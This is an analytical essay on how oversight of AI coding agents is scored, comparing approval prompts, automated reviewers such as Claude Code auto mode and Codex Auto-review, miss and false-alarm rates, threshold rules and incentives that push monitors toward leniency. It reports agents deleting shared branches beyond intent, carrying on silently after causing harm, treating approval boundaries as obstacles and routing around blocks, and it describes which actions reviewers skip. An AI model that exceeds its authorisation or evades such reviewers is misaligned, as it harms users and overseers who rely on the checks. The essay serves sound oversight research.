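# Scoring the Oversight of AI Agents by How Little It Interrupts Them

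## How AI agents are stopped, and how the stopping is scored

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending data. Coding agents, which write and test software, often work on a programmer's computer with that programmer's access rights. Some of their actions can destroy work or leak secrets, so developers pair them with monitors, which are people or programs that check an agent's actions and can stop them or raise an alarm. Developers often judge a monitor by how seldom it interrupts the agent, because interruptions are much easier to count than the dangerous actions the monitor misses. But a monitor that interrupts less may be missing more of those actions.

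Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. A programmer tells the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and copies of it can sit both on the programmer's laptop and on a server the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones and issues a command to delete them, but the programmer may have meant only the copies on the laptop.

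### A person, an automated reviewer, or nobody

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the delete command triggers an approval prompt, which asks the programmer to allow or refuse the command before it runs. Whether this saves the branches depends on the programmer paying attention and the command being readable. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and traced 31 of them partly to prompts that gave the user too little to judge by. A prompt shows the text of a command but not its effects, so if the command deletes branches by pattern, their names may not appear. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites earlier research in which people shown a permission request did not necessarily understand it.

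Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs fewer approval prompts because it runs in a sandbox, a technical limit on which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. Under the usual settings described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it must ask before changing files elsewhere or using the network. Deleting branches on a server requires network access, so the agent would still have to ask the programmer.

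The programmer can also hand the decision to an automated reviewer, an AI monitor that allows or blocks an action without asking a person. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Codex's is called Auto-review. According to Anthropic, auto mode would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. If the programmer then specifies which branches on the server to delete, the reviewer can allow the command, but a general "you can delete things" would not be enough. Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

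Auto mode's reviewer skips most file reads and most edits inside the project folder, and Auto-review checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

Finally, the programmer can switch the checks off. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permissions, with a few exceptions for the most destructive commands, and Codex has a full-access mode with no sandbox and no approvals. The delete command then runs unchecked. Many people choose this to avoid the prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, automatic approval of the agent's actions contributed to the trouble.

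### Blocks, stops and alarms

When an automated reviewer refuses an action, the agent normally receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The agent might delete only the local branches, or draw up a list for the programmer. Anthropic describes the effect of a mistaken block as "a single retry". That is fair when another route exists, but if the blocked action was harmless and the only way to do the job, the agent may leave part of the work undone.

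A stop that waits for a person is more disruptive, because it takes the person's attention and delays the work until they answer. For a job left running overnight, that may be the rest of the night. Repeated blocks can also lead to a stop. Claude Code goes back to approval prompts after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. In a scripted run, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic's original design ended the process in that case, but Claude Code now refuses the action and the agent keeps working.

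Developers call this lost time, attention and work friction. An alarm that someone reads afterwards causes the agent no friction. In an example from OpenAI's own offices (OpenAI, 2026), security software on an employee's computer raises an alert that Codex has done something unusual. A second AI system reads the Codex logs, including the original request, the commands and the approvals, and passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behaviour was expected, an honest mistake or something worse. This review takes up the analysts' time and cannot prevent damage done before they look, so the branches are already gone.

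It also needs logs, which Codex exports only if the customer turns the feature on. Reading the finished code is no substitute because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out, the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces.

Zhong and colleagues have built a file system that makes late review more useful by holding an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user accepts or discards them. It would not have helped with the branches, which were on another machine, and reviewing an agent's work cannot undo a password leak.

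### Six rates from 1,000 actions

The usual scores can be defined with an invented example in which an agent carries out 100 tasks of ten actions each. Of these 1,000 actions, 10 are dangerous, so the base rate, the share of actions that are dangerous before any check, is 1%. An automated reviewer steps in 28 times.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
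| Harmless actions | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The 20 harmless actions the reviewer stopped are false positives. The 2 dangerous actions it let run are missed interventions, or misses. Suppose the 28 interventions fall in 25 of the 100 tasks, and each counts as an interruption even if the agent recovers by itself.

| Measure | What it is | This reviewer | A monitor that never steps in |
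|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless actions stopped or flagged | 20/990 = 2.0% | 0% |
| Miss rate | Share of dangerous actions let through | 2/10 = 20% | 100% |
| Recall | Share of dangerous actions caught | 8/10 = 80% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of interventions that concern a real danger | 8/28 = 29% | undefined |
| Approval rate | Share of reviewed actions allowed | 972/1,000 = 97.2% | 100% |
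| Uninterrupted completion rate | Share of tasks finished without a stop | 75/100 = 75% | 100% |

A monitor that never steps in gets a perfect score for uninterrupted completion, the measure on the last line. A monitor that stopped all ten dangerous actions and nothing else would score 90% if those actions fell in ten different tasks, so it would rank below having no oversight at all.

The measures also differ in what it takes to compute them. Approval rate and uninterrupted completion rate can be computed from a log, without anyone deciding which actions were dangerous. For precision, someone has to judge the 28 actions that the reviewer stopped. Those judgments also give a close estimate of the false-positive rate, because when dangerous actions are rare, the number of harmless actions is close to the total. For the miss rate, someone also has to go through the 972 actions that the reviewer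 allowed and find the 2 that it should have stopped.

To make those judgments, whoever labels the actions must know what the user wanted as well as the text of the command. If the programmer had asked to delete those branches from the server, the same delete command would belong in the harmless row.

Every automated reviewer steps in when its suspicion exceeds some threshold, whether or not that threshold is explicit. Raising the threshold moves actions, usually some from both rows of the first table, from the left column to the right. The best threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a needless stop, and on the base rate of actions that should be stopped.

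### The figures that developers publish

"Uninterrupted completion rate" is a descriptive label, not an industry standard, but developers publish similar measures. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with OpenAI's automated reviewer than with manual approval. They illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued in a safer way. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, compared with the 720 interruptions that manual approval would have required.

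With seven denials, the approval rate is about 99% if one counts only the actions under review, and 99.93% if one counts every action. The number of interruptions also depends on whether one counts the seven blocks or the three stops. None of these figures shows whether any of the 713 approved actions was dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues measured dangerous approvals separately, on test cases, and published both sets of results.

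Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes work that used to stall on approvals and "now runs uninterrupted", and reports that roughly 10% of one customer's session transcripts include a denial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites the same figure as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure is decent evidence that most sessions run without a block, but it doesn't show how many of the denials were deserved or what the reviewer let through in the other 90%.

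### Why misses are harder to see

Programmers notice an interruption right away, whether they have to answer a prompt or come back from lunch to find the agent waiting. People discover a miss late or never. A colleague may look for a deleted branch a month later and have no reason to connect its absence with an agent. Sometimes nobody needed the branch, so no harm reveals the miss, although the next miss might do harm. Scoring oversight is difficult because it means weighing obvious interruptions against misses that mostly go unnoticed.

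Zhong and colleagues gathered public reports of harm. Where a report showed when the user became aware of the harm, 83% had noticed it immediately, 10% later, and 8% were still unaware. These figures probably understate how often harm goes unnoticed, because harm that nobody has noticed is rarely reported. The 8% are in the collection only because security researchers found them, typically as silent theft of credentials. Users could not count on the agent to alert them, since in 68% of the cases with a known reaction it went on as if nothing had happened. Delay also matters because 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover.

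An agent's error can go unnoticed even when someone deliberately checks the result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a biology laboratory that asked agents to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. One agent was supposed to compute an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. Because that fly happened to move at about the average speed, the answer fell within the permitted error. The scientists found the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Nothing dangerous happened, but a monitor that checked only the output would have passed the work. Passi and Singh argue that market incentives often reward seamless completion over work that people can inspect.

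### How far each kind of evidence reaches

Decision theory yields the number of misses worth accepting at given costs. It cannot supply the number that occur.

Tests on labelled actions produce a miss rate because someone has already decided which actions are dangerous. That rate describes only the test set, and real examples of dangerous actions are scarce. Anthropic's set had 52, because for each one the agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to capture and label it. A single extra miss therefore moves the rate by about two percentage points. The set also includes only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases for a similar reason, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous situations. Developers can make as many synthetic cases as they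 like, but they can't be sure how closely those cases resemble real ones. Attacks by hired testers are good for exposing ways to get past a reviewer, but Anthropic warns against treating the miss rate on such attacks as the rate on real traffic.

Controlled experiments can test people as well as programs. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command, so any approval was clearly a miss. However, the experimenters chose the danger and its timing, and the testers were not working on their own code.

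Usage records cover ordinary work on a far larger scale and give exact counts of prompts, approvals and blocks, but these counts don't distinguish a wrongly approved deletion from a rightly approved one. Anthropic partly addressed this by taking sessions that its safety systems had flagged and grading them for harm. This can find real misses, but only in the flagged sessions.

Older fields also have gaps in their data. Hospitals record how patients fare whether or not an alarm sounded, so researchers can look for harm after staff have cut the number of alarms. But serious events are rare, and a small study may find none whether or not the change was harmful. In a security operations center, where a team monitors an organization's computer systems for attacks, the alert logs can show how analysts handled each alert but contain no trace of an attack that raised none. Accident investigators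 can reconstruct a missed warning in great detail. But because they start from the disaster, they seldom know how many times people ignored the same warning and nothing happened, so they cannot calculate how often ignoring it leads to disaster.

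## Theory: how costs and base rates set the right amount of interruption

An automated reviewer can rarely establish that a command is dangerous. At best it can estimate a probability, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be before the reviewer interrupts the agent.

### The threshold rule

Let C_M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse off people are if a dangerous action runs than if the monitor stops it. Let C_F be the cost of stopping a harmless action. If an action has a probability q of being dangerous, letting it run costs q × C_M on average, and stopping it costs (1 − q) × C_F. Stopping is cheaper when

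q > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is as bad as 99 needless stops, the monitor should stop every action that is more than 1% likely to be dangerous. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 actions it stops will be harmless, which is the right result when a miss is that much worse than a needless stop. Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical statistics, derives the rule by weighing the expected benefit of treating a sick patient against the expected loss from treating a healthy one.

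In practice the monitor has only ambiguous evidence, such as the wording of a command. Signal detection theory describes how to make decisions from such evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with a test for the eye disease glaucoma. In the example, healthy eyes have pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 30 can come from either, so any cut-off in the overlap produces errors. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also flags more healthy eyes, and only a better test can reduce both missed cases and false alarms.

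The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it turns up with dangerous actions than with harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an action is dangerous are the odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by this ratio. If p is the base rate, the odds beforehand are p/(1 − p), and the threshold rule becomes

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (C_F/C_M)

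Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Suppose a miss costs as much as 100 needless stops. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the monitor should step in when a dangerous action is at least about 10 times as likely as a harmless one to produce the evidence observed. If only 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, that ratio has to be about 100. The required probability of danger is about 1% in both cases, but reaching that probability takes stronger evidence when danger is rarer.

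A monitor's threshold can therefore become wrong when the monitor is put to a new use. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers had chosen cut-offs for screening donated blood. The cut-offs stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, although throwing away a clean pint of blood does far less harm than wrongly telling someone that they may be infected. They also stayed the same across groups whose estimated infection rates ran from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Even if the harm from each kind of error had stayed the same, the best likelihood-ratio threshold would have ranged from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

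### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what low base rates mean for intrusion detection systems, which search computer logs for signs of an attack. The paper's example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two attacks a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an attack.

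Grouping the records in tens gives the site 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only 2% of its alarms will be real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the detector could flag no more than 1 harmless event in 100,000. Catching more attacks hardly helps, since at that low false-positive rate, going from 70% of attacks caught to all of them raises the share of real alarms only from 58% to 66%.

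People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such cases, which is the "fallacy" in the title. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, because a security officer who sees so many will learn to ignore every alarm. No one had yet run experiments on this in computer security, and Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations and other industrial plants.

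The arithmetic is sound, but a low share of real alarms is not enough reason to switch a monitor off. By the threshold rule, an alarm that is right 2% of the time is worth checking if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a needless check, as a break-in may well be. Axelsson's point about capacity is harder to answer. One officer with other duties can investigate only so many alarms a day, so the hundredth false alarm does more damage than the first, because it takes time away from the real ones. C_F then grows with the number of alarms, and a single fixed figure for it is too low. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to both acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

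Axelsson also calculated how often the absence of an alarm means the absence of an attack. The figure was close to 100% whatever share of attacks the detector caught, and Axelsson found no cause for concern. But the high figure is not reassuring, because 99.998% of records are harmless and even a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about that share of them. Similarly, a long run of approved actions without trouble is mostly evidence that dangerous actions are rare.

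### Two settings of one reviewer

Anthropic's published error rates for Claude Code's reviewer show how the costs and the base rate combine. The reviewer has a fast first filter and a slower second check that rechecks whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second check, the reviewer blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of dangerous ones.

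Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. The filter alone, which is the stricter setting, makes about 8,490 needless blocks, and the full system makes about 400. The filter alone makes roughly 8,090 more needless blocks but misses about 10 fewer dangerous actions. It is the better setting only if one miss is worse than about 780 needless blocks.

| Base rate | Extra needless blocks per 100,000 actions | Misses avoided | A miss must cost more than |
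|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,019 | 104 | 77 needless blocks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,092 | 10.4 | 778 needless blocks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,099 | 1.04 | 7,788 needless blocks |

The number of extra blocks hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all actions are harmless in every case. The number of misses avoided falls by a factor of ten with each row, so a miss must be about ten times as harmful to justify the extra blocks.

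The harm done by 780 needless blocks depends on the kind of block. If the agent tries another way and loses half a minute each time, it loses six and a half hours in total. If it waits five minutes for a person each time, it loses 65 hours. If all hours are equally valuable, preventing a miss that would destroy 12 hours of a colleague's work would justify the stricter setting in the first case but not in the second. Reducing the delay from each block can therefore justify blocking more often.

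The break-even figures are rough. The false-positive rates come from 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and the miss rates from the company's set of 52 dangerous actions, so nobody has measured both rates on the same actions. The two miss rates differ by five or six of the 52 actions. If the true difference were half as large, the break-even figure would double.

### Net benefit and the exchange rate

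In medicine, Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) puts both kinds of error on one scale by using the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. That probability shows how the patient weighs a needless treatment against a missed disease. A patient who would accept treatment at a 10% risk of disease is accepting nine needless treatments for each necessary one.

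Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare this to converting currencies. To work out the profit on wine bought in euros and sold in dollars, a merchant needs an exchange rate. To compare medical tests, a doctor needs one between diseases found and needless procedures. With N cases in total and a threshold probability t, the formula is

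net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor, t/(1 − t), is the exchange rate, and it equals C_F/C_M.

In their example, 100 men have suspicious blood tests, and 25 of them have an aggressive prostate cancer. If doctors biopsy everyone, they find all 25 cancers and perform 75 needless biopsies. If they use a new blood marker to choose whom to biopsy, they find 22 cancers and perform 50 needless biopsies. A urologist willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer values each cancer found at nine needless biopsies. At that rate, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9, or about 16.7 per 100 men, and using the marker has a net benefit of 22 − 50/9, or about 16.4. The marker is therefore slightly worse, even though it spares 25 men a needless biopsy. A urologist who valued a cancer at fewer than about eight needless biopsies would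 prefer the marker.

The same calculation works for the two reviewer settings. The figures below are for 100,000 actions with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Each figure is the number of dangerous actions caught minus the needless blocks, converted to the same unit at the exchange rate.

| Policy | Miss costs 10 needless blocks | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
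| Full system | 43 | 79 | 82.6 | 83 |
| First filter alone | −756 | 8.5 | 84.9 | 92.6 |
| Block everything | −9,890 | −899 | 0.1 | 90 |

At 10 or 100 needless blocks per miss, the full system is clearly best. At 1,000 the filter has a small lead, and at 10,000 even blocking everything beats the full system. A team that does not know its exact exchange rate can still use the table by deciding which columns are plausible. Vickers and colleagues likewise recommend plotting net benefit over a reasonable range of exchange rates.

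Choosing a setting implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a needless block, even if the developer would rather not make one. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that any cut-off is optimal for some ratio of costs, whether or not the people using it had one in mind. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and error rates are the only consideration, preferring the full system to the filter implies that a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. Preferring it to no reviewer at all implies that a miss is more than about five times as bad. Running costs matter too, so these figures are limits on what such a choice implies, and they do not show what Anthropic's engineers believe.

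A monitor's threshold can imply that a missed violation is little or no worse than a false alarm. *SafetyDrift* (2026) presents a monitor that estimates the probability that an agent's task will end in a safety violation. The paper calls thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 "favorable" because the monitor then detects over 90% of violations with a false-positive rate below 15%. If the estimates are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 is right only when a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.4 only when a miss is 1.5 times as bad. Both ratios are far too low for a violation such as a leaked password.

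Summary scores also set an exchange rate between misses and false positives. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, treats the two as equally bad. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, having no reviewer scores highest, because blocking nothing is 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.6% for the full system and 91.5% for the filter. Youden's index, the share of dangerous actions caught minus the share of harmless ones stopped, reverses that order. The filter scores 84.9%, the full system 82.6%, and blocking nothing zero.

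Youden's index gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which, as Smits shows, makes the weight of a single error depend on the base rate. One miss counts as much as three false alarms when a quarter of cases are positive, and as much as 999 when 1 in 1,000 is positive. Those weights may be sensible for some dangers, but few people who use the index have chosen them. *StepSafe* (2026), which tests monitors that judge an agent's proposed actions, uses the index on the grounds that it weighs a missed violation and a false alarm equally regardless of the base rate, which is true of the error rates but not of individual errors.

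A fixed limit on false positives has a similar effect. Suppose a company lets its reviewer block at most 1% of harmless actions, and the weakest evidence that still triggers a block has a likelihood ratio of 20. By the threshold rule, if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, this cut-off treats one miss as being as bad as about 50 needless blocks. With the same limit, the figure is only about 5 if 1 action in 100 is dangerous, and about 500 if 1 in 10,000 is. The company would unintentionally give each miss the least weight where dangerous actions are most common.

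### Unequal and irreversible harms

So far we have treated every miss as equally harmful, but in practice the harm to users of coding agents ranges from a deleted scratch file to a lost database. Suppose one monitor misses 17 actions that each do as much harm as 10 needless blocks, while another misses a single action that does as much harm as 100,000 needless blocks. The second monitor has the lower miss rate, but its one miss does almost 600 times as much harm as the first monitor's 17 combined.

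The threshold rule can handle this if C_M is the harm the particular action could do. A 0.1% chance of wiping a customer database may then justify a stop even though a 20% chance of deleting a temporary file does not. A score can do the same by weighting each error by the loss it causes. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026), a study of monitors that restart struggling agents, gives the general form. The loss from a decision rule is the average, over all decisions, of the gap in value between the better and the worse choice, with the gap counted as zero when the rule picks the better one. Errors on close calls therefore add little to the loss, and a few errors on serious cases can outweigh all the others.

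Some tests of agents do grade severity. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which looks for harmful behaviour set off by innocent requests, scores each run from 0 to 100 and tells the grader to consider reversibility, the scope of the impact and the parts of the system affected. This is better than a simple count, but the scores are too close together to represent costs. Fully harmful behaviour scores 100, only twice the 50 given to partially harmful behaviour, while a lost database can cost thousands of times as much as a lost file.

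Sorting actions by how easily people can undo them is a cruder form of severity weighting that doesn't require exact costs. Anthropic exempts most edits inside the project folder from review because programmers can inspect and reverse them through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. It also warns that the reviewer does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Both choices follow from the threshold rule, under which stopping an action requires less suspicion as C_M increases.

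The rule also handles irreversible harm poorly because it works with averages. A disaster can put a small company out of business even if saving a few seconds on each of a million actions outweighs it on average. After a needless stop, the user can usually still approve the action a minute later, but nobody can recall a leaked secret. That is a good reason to set C_M well above the immediate cost of repair.

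Someone has to assign even the worst harms a large but finite cost, however uncomfortable that is. If a harm's cost is infinite, the threshold falls to zero and the monitor has to stop everything. Aircraft inspectors cannot work that way either. Swets and colleagues observe that a missed crack in a wing can kill many passengers, while a false alarm only takes a plane out of service, which argues for acting on slight evidence. But cracks are so rare that inspectors who did so would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

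### When nobody knows the base rate

The base rate of dangerous actions matters as much as the costs, and it is harder to measure because dangerous actions can go unnoticed. It also varies with the type of work. In *SafetyDrift*'s tests, 100% of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of system administration and debugging tasks. These are per-task rates from one set of experiments, and per-action rates would be lower. Even so, a single average would be badly wrong for either group.

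The best choice is sometimes clear even when the base rate is uncertain. With the two settings described above, at 1 dangerous action in 1,000, the full system beats both the filter and no reviewer if a miss is as bad as about 5 to 780 needless blocks. At 1 in 10,000, the range is about 48 to 7,800. Someone who thinks the true rate lies between these two can therefore choose the full system if they consider a miss as bad as about 48 to 780 needless blocks. Outside that range, it is worth paying people to label a sample of actions before choosing.

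The base rate can also change after someone has set the threshold. A more careful agent attempts fewer dangerous actions, which makes a larger share of its monitor's alarms false and justifies fewer interruptions. An attacker who plants malicious instructions in a web page can make dangerous actions more common without warning, and a threshold based on last month's ordinary traffic would then be too high.

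### Who pays for which mistake

The costs in the rule are totals, but they may fall on different people. The programmer bears the cost of every needless stop. If the agent deletes a shared branch, though, the loss may fall on a colleague, and if it leaks customer records, on people who have never heard of the agent. Suppose a miss costs as much as 100 needless stops, but the programmer bears only a tenth of that. The monitor should step in at a 1% chance of danger if everyone's costs count, but only above 9% if just the programmer's do. A programmer who rationally weighed only their own costs would therefore let through an action with a 5% chance of danger, even though the total costs justify stopping it.

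Net benefit avoids much of this problem in the prostate example because each man faces both the risk of a needless biopsy and the risk of a missed cancer, so his own preference is a reasonable guide. Other medical decisions are less clear-cut. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that people in health care trade the two errors against each other "knowingly or unknowingly", and that it is often unclear whether the trade fits the values of the people affected.

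Anthropic describes auto mode as balancing users' desire not to be interrupted against the need to avoid harmful actions. Users are well placed to report how much they mind interruptions. To learn how important it is to avoid harmful actions, a developer would also have to ask the people whose servers, code and data the agent can reach, most of whom are not the developer's customers.

### Scoring monitors by what their alarms achieve

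The threshold rule assumes that stopping a dangerous action prevents the harm. Two papers from October 2026 tested whether acting on alarms from monitors that predict task failure improved the outcome. Neither paper focuses on dangerous actions, but the same reasoning applies to them.

Jain and Vedam, of the software company Intuit, studied what happens when an agent abandons an attempt and starts again with its remaining budget. In their hypothetical example, a monitor that is 90% accurate can lower or raise the success rate, depending on how often restarted attempts succeed. Of 100 attempts, 50 would fail and 50 would succeed if left alone, and the monitor restarts 45 of the failures and 5 of the successes. If restarted attempts never succeed, the monitor rescues no failures and ruins 5 successes, which lowers the success rate by five percentage points. If restarted attempts succeed 80%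 of the time, it rescues 36 failures and ruins one success, which raises the rate by 35 points.

Their experiments used 19 bug reports from SymPy, a mathematics library, and an agent that could call its AI model up to 30 times per attempt. They replayed recorded attempts to estimate the effect of restarting any that had not succeeded after 16 calls. On the first seven tasks, restarting raised the success rate with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 82.86% to 85.14%. The whole gain came from one failed attempt on one task. With a DeepSeek model that solved the same tasks more slowly, the same rule cut the success rate from 68.57% to 26.29%, because it discarded attempts that were about to succeed. On 12 further tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting never helped. The seven easy tasks succeeded either way, and the only success on the five hard tasks came at call 23, after the cut-off.

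Jain and Vedam then asked, for each task and each of six possible restart times, whether the data could show that restarting or continuing was better. Of the 103 comparisons in which some attempt was still running, none passed their strict statistical test. With five attempts per task, this result reflects the amount of data more than the merits of restarting. The experiments also used a timer in place of a trained monitor, so the swing from −5 to +35 points was calculated rather than measured. The calculation is still correct, and it shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a monitor is worth having.

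*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested working monitors on simulated robot arms, which stopped and restarted their task when an alarm sounded. Five common measures of how well and how early the monitors detected failure were favourable in 61 of 75 cases. The study also compared the cost of acting on the alarms with the cost of never intervening, and acting on them cost less in none of 15 cases.

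False alarms explain much of the difference. In one set of tasks, where 14% of runs failed, a monitor that watched for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures. Its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 5% of successful runs, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. Above about 1%, needless restarts cancelled out the savings from catching failures. Even for a detector that caught every failure immediately, the limit would have been only about 3%. A simple timer that stopped every run at step 168 did better than the monitor and about as well as never intervening.

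The robot tests don't justify interrupting rarely when monitoring dangerous actions, because every failure in them was a task that ran out of time. A miss wasted only a little effort, and the threshold rule favours few interruptions when misses do so little harm. In another set of robot tasks, where 34% of runs failed, one monitor did better than never intervening. With the same monitors, the extra cost of acting on alarms fell by a factor of between 3 and 13 when the robot made a short recovery movement instead of starting again.

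For dangerous actions, C_M should therefore be the harm a block actually prevents. Blocking the branch deletion prevents the full loss of the branches only if the agent does not then delete them with another command. If agents found another harmful route after half of all correct blocks, correct blocks would prevent half as much harm on average, and the stricter setting in the example would be worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous action exceeded that of about 1,560 needless blocks instead of 780. A block also prevents less harm if it comes too late. In *SafetyDrift*, a monitor that looked for suspicious keywords caught only 44.7% of violations, because it could raise a flag only once the agent invoked a dangerous tool, which was often too late.

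## Theory: why counting interruptions pulls monitors toward leniency

The threshold rule is meant for someone who wants to minimise the total loss from both errors, but the engineers who tune a monitor may also have to show progress on a score. If that score counts interruptions, they have reason to set the threshold higher than the rule would.

### Effort follows the measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) presents an economic model of workers who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. It introduces the model with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder, while critics expected it to draw time away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. The model also fits an engineer who tunes a monitor, because needless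 blocks are the part of that job that is easy to measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. Let t₁ be the effort spent on detail and t₂ the effort spent on punctuality. They assume that only the total, t₁ + t₂, matters to the contractor, who will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. They also assume that the job is worthless if t₁ is zero.

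If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, every hour moved from detail to punctuality raises the contractor's pay without extra effort. The contractor moves all of them, so t₁ falls to zero and the job is worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes, so the best bonus is zero.

An engineer who gets credit for reducing blocks likewise gains nothing from reading approved actions to look for misses. A monitor that catches nothing is worthless, however rarely it interrupts. The extreme conclusion doesn't apply here, because engineers care about safety for its own sake and developers do measure some misses. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general result does apply. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for time.

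This applies only when the two tasks compete. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both. For example, giving a monitor better information about what the user has authorised can reduce both misses and needless blocks. Raising the threshold for blocking reduces needless blocks but increases misses, though it is usually much less work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the others to someone else, with weak ones. A developer could have one team reduce needless blocks and another look for misses. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employer can divide tasks freely, but they warn that this is often untrue, since a worker can always trade care for speed on the same piece of work. The same problem applies to a monitor because both teams share one threshold, so the team looking for misses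 would need the power to veto changes to it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends that the people who approve an agent's work should not benefit from the approval. OpenAI applies this idea to Codex by having a separate agent make approval decisions. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the main agent is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle to finishing the task. The separation protects the decision from the main agent's incentives, but not from the incentives of the engineers who tune the reviewing agent.

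### Visible gains and invisible losses

Even an engineer who cares equally about both errors can measure false positives far more precisely than misses. Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about 40 needless blocks in 10,000 actions, has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The miss rate of 17%, or about 9 of 52 dangerous actions, has an interval of about 9% to 30%.

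These intervals use Wilson's method, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The usual textbook formula understates the uncertainty. In the paper's simulations with 100 test questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's method treats each action as independent, but actions from the same session tend to resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is probably larger for both rates.

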